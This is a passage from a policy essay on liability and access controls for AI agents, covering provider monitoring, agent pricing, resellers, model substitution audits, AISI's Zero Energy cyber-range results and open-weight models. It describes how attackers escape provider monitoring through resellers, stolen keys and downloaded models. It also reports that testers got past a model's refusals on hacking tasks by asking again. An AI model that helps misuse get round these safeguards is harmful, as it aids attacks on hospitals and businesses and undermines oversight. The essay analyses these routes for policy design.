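Like identity checks, monitoring can create evidence against the provider. Suppose a provider's classifier flags the agent mapping the hospital's network, nobody looks at the alert for two weeks, and the attacker steals 50,000 patient records. The hospital can argue that the provider ignored a warning. If the provider had never monitored the account, the hospital would find it harder to show that the provider could have foreseen the attack. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the provider to monitor less.

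Advising a provider not to monitor its customers' agents is risky, because a court can find a company careless for failing to take an ordinary precaution, and monitoring is becoming ordinary among the large providers. California is already using missed warning signs against OpenAI, but a company with no warning system would hardly look more careful. A legal duty to monitor would also remove the advantage of not knowing about misuse. Courts should judge a provider by whether it handled alerts reasonably, given how many were false. Leaving an alert unreviewed for two weeks would be difficult to defend, but a provider that reviewed the alert and cleared the account by honest mistake might not be negligent.

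Moran's bill offers developers some protection. Nobody could use a report, or material created only to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments could not use the submitted information to regulate or punish the developer, though they could use it to prevent a danger to the public. The developer would still be liable for the incident if somebody proved it with information obtained independently.

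This is a reasonable trade for the report itself, because companies will write more candidly if their words can't be used against them. The restriction on governments is harder to justify. If a report revealed that a developer had ignored the same weakness for a year, an agency would need proof from another source to bring a case. The hospital would still depend on the provider's original logs, which the bill does not require the provider to keep. Congress could fix this by requiring a developer to preserve the relevant logs as soon as it had something to report, so that they still existed when the hospital asked a court for them.

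## Prices, resold access and downloadable models

Identity checks and monitoring work only while customers must go through the provider to use its model. Payment helps with both, because billing requires an account, a payment method and a measure of usage. An attacker can avoid some of these controls by using a free service or buying from a reseller, and nearly all of them by downloading a model and running it privately.

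### The bill for 200 steps

API customers pay by the token, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit. Providers also set rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send each minute. They commonly give new API customers a low monthly spending limit and raise it as the customers pay their bills.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Fable 5.2 as for Mythos 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent's input grows quickly because the software sends the whole history again at every step. To reduce this cost, Anthropic can store text that its model has already processed, which is called caching, and charge $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. Anthropic has usually charged a quarter more than the normal input price to store new text for five minutes, which would be $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.2.

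Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to repair a fault in a company's software. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, 500 that the agent writes and 1,500 that its tools return. The agent rereads all the earlier text at every step, so it reads 418,000 tokens at the last step and 43.8 million over the whole task.

| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
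|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 418,000 | $3.34 | $4.18 |
| Input sent again | 43,382,000 | $347.06 | $8.68 |
| Output | 100,000 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | | $354.40 | $16.86 |

With caching, pausing for human approval also adds a small cost. If the agent stops halfway through a task and its owner takes ten minutes to answer, the cached text expires, and processing it again costs about $2. Ten such pauses would more than double the bill. Caching the text for an hour would avoid most of this extra cost and add about $2.50 to the task, but a builder that keeps the five-minute setting gives its customers a reason to switch approvals off.

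### What a provider can control through the bill

Paying by card or bank account usually reveals a customer's name, although criminals can use stolen cards. A spending limit also restricts how much each account can do. A new account with a limit of $100 a month could pay for five of these repair tasks, so a group would need 2,000 accounts to run 10,000 attacks of the same length in a month. If a customer asks for a higher limit, the provider can use the request to check who they are.

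Customers who pay by the token also have a reason to read their bills. The criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks might have been caught much sooner if the key's owner had set an alert for unusual spending.

| | Pay per token | Subscription | Free service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment trail | Yes | Yes | No | Only for rented computers |
| Limit on scale | Spending and rate limits | Usage limits | Rate limits | The user's hardware |
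| Would the owner notice a stolen login? | Probably, from the bill | Perhaps, if the allowance ran out | Probably not | There is no login to steal |
| Can the provider stop a user? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a new account is free | No |

### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026 a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. It could use tools and read about a million tokens at once, so people could run long agent tasks on it for free. OpenRouter said only that the provider was a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counts 20 such releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. One of the models had stayed anonymous for more than eight months.

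Users tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to reveal its maker, and every attempt failed. Xi had more success by counting tokens. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so Xi sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and to known models and compared the counts. Whatever the length of the text, Ox Alpha's count was 75 tokens higher than the counts for two GLM-5 models from the Chinese company Z.ai. A fixed hidden instruction would explain the difference. Three unrelated models seemed to match on short texts, but not on longer ones. On 26 August, three days after Xi's analysis, the official announcement identified Ox Alpha as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

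During those six days, somebody harmed by an agent running on Ox Alpha could not have named the provider. Users also did not know whose rules governed the text they sent. OpenRouter presumably knew who the provider was, so a platform that hides a provider's name should have to disclose it to a victim who obtains a court order.

### When Anthropic stopped covering other companies' agents

With a subscription, customers pay nothing extra for another hour of agent work until they reach the usage limit. An agent can use the whole allowance every day because it doesn't need breaks to eat and sleep as people do. In early 2026, many Claude subscribers were using their subscriptions this way with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

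Anthropic told customers that from 4 April their subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and other third-party agent software. According to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, customers could instead pay for extra use or switch to the API, and Anthropic offered them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. The Next Web (2026) calls the change the end of a quiet subsidy and reports that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, a heavy user puts OpenClaw's metered cost at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over a month of daily use.

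Anthropic then planned a broader change for 15 June. Subscribers would get a separate credit of $20 to $200 a month for automated use, charged at full API prices, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start, according to its notice *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. The notice also says that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits", so Anthropic seems to have relaxed the April rule for at least some of them. Since 7 October, its Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credits, but agents that sign in with a subscription still count against that subscription's limits.

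In its April email, Anthropic attributed the change to limited capacity, not safety, but the change still affected how people ran their agents. Someone paying $50 a day has a good reason to switch off an agent that is doing nothing useful, while a subscriber has almost none. But the person paying $50 a day may instead move the agent to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, or to a downloaded one that nobody monitors.

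The April rule also favoured Anthropic's own products, because subscriptions continued to cover Claude Code. Perplexity complains of similar favouritism by Amazon. Anthropic can reasonably decline to subsidise other companies' software, but customers who have built their work around one provider's subscription can suddenly become unable to afford their agent.

### Is $168 a barrier?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its security design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weaknesses. An agent started on a connected computer with none of the company's passwords and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems.

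AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

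These figures depend on conditions that a criminal would not usually find:

- AISI used models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, which the public cannot buy.
- The network had automated protection on its computers but no person or AI system responding to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates.
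- A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the computers meant to stand in their way.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old software. Some of these differences made the attack harder, because old software often gives attackers an easy way in.

AISI also notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance could have improved the results. The test is therefore good evidence that the computing for a serious attack is cheap, but it does not show what an attack on a particular company would cost.

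A cost of $168 would hardly deter someone planning a single attack, but it matters more to someone who attacks many companies and mostly fails. If each attempt cost $168 and one in 100 succeeded, each success would cost $16,800. A criminal demanding a large ransom could still profit, but one stealing a few customer records might not. At $1 an attempt, each success would cost $100, and attacking very small businesses would become worthwhile.

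The price could fall that far fairly soon. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of the Zero Energy attack fell at that rate for two years, it would be:

$168 ÷ (13 × 13) = $0.99

That calculation is very uncertain. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which are quite different from a 15-hour attack. The rate also slows with time. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some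 levels of performance.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyses more than 21,000 posted prices and finds a much slower fall. Adjusted for model quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models used more reasoning tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Cost of the $168 attack after two years |
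|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye's average) | $0.99 |
| 4.7-fold (their rate for older levels of performance) | $7.61 |
| About twofold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $39 |
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | $168 |

AISI's own results fit a rapid fall in price better. The same attack cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and $168 with its November successor, a drop of 61% in about two months. That is only one comparison, though, and it uses a fixed benchmark. Companies repair the weaknesses that models find, so an attacker in 2028 will face different defences.

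If price stops few attackers, providers have to rely more on access controls to prevent misuse. Token prices will probably become less effective at discouraging misuse every year.

### Why people buy from resellers

A reseller buys or takes access to a model and sells it to others. Many are legitimate, such as cloud companies that offer several providers' models on one bill. Others serve customers that a provider refuses to sell to, such as the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

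Price differences also encourage resale. If a provider charges less for the same usage by subscription than through the API, a reseller can open many subscriptions, pool them and sell the usage by the token. Bulk discounts and free trial credits can also make resale profitable, as can stolen access keys, which cost a thief almost nothing.

EvoLink's *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing* (2026) listed the model in July at 10% below Anthropic's price, which an ordinary bulk discount could explain. An advert on *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator* offered it at about 70% off, took payment in cryptocurrency and let customers sign up without a card. The advert does not explain how the seller could afford this. A discount that large should at least make a buyer ask where the access comes from.

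When access is resold, the provider may see only the reseller's accounts. It then cannot tell a hospital's agent from an attacker's by who paid, and banning an account can cut off both.

Responsibility depends on how the reseller got its access. An authorised reseller's contract with the provider can require the reseller to pass on the usage policy, identify its customers and suspend them. An unauthorised reseller's customers may have no agreement with the provider, so the provider can enforce its policy only by cutting off access or suing the reseller.

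A victim would usually have a stronger negligence claim against the reseller than against the provider. The reseller dealt directly with the attacker, and if it advertised access without checks, it would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. But the reseller may be abroad or stop trading under its old name, and the victim would then have to try to find the attacker.

If the reseller used a stolen key, terms like AWS's could leave the key's owner, perhaps a small company, owing thousands of dollars for usage by strangers' agents. To claim against the company, a third party would have to show that the company had been careless with the key. It would be fairer for the provider to bear charges that its systems should have flagged as abnormal.

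### Paying for one model and getting another

A customer also cannot easily tell whether a reseller is using the model it advertises. The reseller can profit by sending requests to a cheaper model and charging for the expensive one. If an agent running on the cheaper model deletes a database, the agent's builder may blame the provider of the advertised model, which was never used.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a reseller is supplying the genuine model. The tester asks the genuine model for obscure facts at the edge of its knowledge, keeps the questions it answers consistently, even if wrongly, and then puts those questions to the reseller's version. In one comparison, genuine models departed from their own earlier answers on about 7% to 16% of such questions, while other models' answers differed from the genuine model's on about 21% to 56%. If the reseller's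 version disagrees much more often than the genuine model's normal variation would explain, it is probably a different model or a heavily altered one.

In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense for a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. On six real platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 services as inconsistent with the model they advertised, mostly services selling expensive models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 28 honest services would produce one or two flags, so seven are unlikely to be due to chance. The sample is too small to estimate how common substitution is across the market. Another audit, which Xi cites, found that 45.83% of checks on unofficial services failed, but it used a different method and sample.

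An audit with this method costs about $0.67 for a model as expensive as GPT-6 Astra, so a builder could afford to run one every day. The audit can show that a reseller was probably substituting models that week, but not which model handled the request that deleted the database. The builder would need the reseller's records to find that out, and a reseller that had cheated its customers would have little reason to keep accurate records.

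On 24 November the NCSC warned about attackers who use resellers or downloadable models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking software, designed for authorised security tests, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software runs agents that search a network exhaustively and without pause. The NCSC said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, were noisy enough to detect easily, and were nearly all preventable with good security practice.

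### Four to seven months

Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, the company that trained it cannot read their requests, suspend them or take the model back. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. When AISI tested open-weight models on hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

These models are slightly weaker than the best ones sold through paid access. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. The gap may be smaller for general ability. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones.

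If AISI's range applies to Zero Energy, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps closed models have made since April 2026.

Critics of duties on paid access can therefore argue that the duties are futile. A criminal who would fail an identity check can wait a few months and download a model without one. Honest customers would still have to show passports and have their requests monitored. Some would switch to open-weight models to avoid this, so providers would see less of what agents do. The criminal also wouldn't need a data centre for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the leading ones by a year or less.

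The Zero Energy results are a good reason to reject the strong version of this argument. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began releasing in June, failed every time it tried to break into a well-protected network. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every attempt it finished. Keeping attackers a few months behind can therefore make a large difference for the hardest targets, even if it makes almost none for a company that has left a password on a public website.

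The delay also gives defenders time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have a weakness that only the newest models can find, and 100 of them repair it each month. Attackers who get the ability immediately can attack all 1,000, but if they get it five months later, only 500 are still vulnerable. The delay helps only if hospitals have access to the newest models, or to somebody who uses them, and act on what they find. The NCSC's warning suggests that many organisations still have not fixed weaknesses that were well known before these models existed.

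Price may keep some users on monitored services. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear because leading models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. This is plausible for businesses that would pay a little more for a reliable service. But attackers value freedom from monitoring more than a lower price, and open models can be much cheaper anyway. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

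The futility argument also does not apply to honest customers such as PocketOS and the plumbing wholesaler, who had no reason to avoid a provider's controls. A rule requiring Railway to delay deletions, or a builder to block emails to strangers, would have protected them just as well even if their agents had run on downloaded models.

The strictest checks against deliberate misuse should apply to abilities that downloadable models do not yet have. Once a downloadable model has one of these abilities, a passport check for it mostly inconveniences honest people, and the government should consider dropping the check. AISI already runs the comparisons needed for that decision.

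Many people who use open-weight models still pay a company to run them, because the largest models need expensive computers. That company can keep logs, set spending limits and suspend customers, as a provider can. A law that applied only to the company that trained the model would not cover the company that runs it, so duties to identify and monitor customers should apply to whoever sells access to a sufficiently dangerous model.
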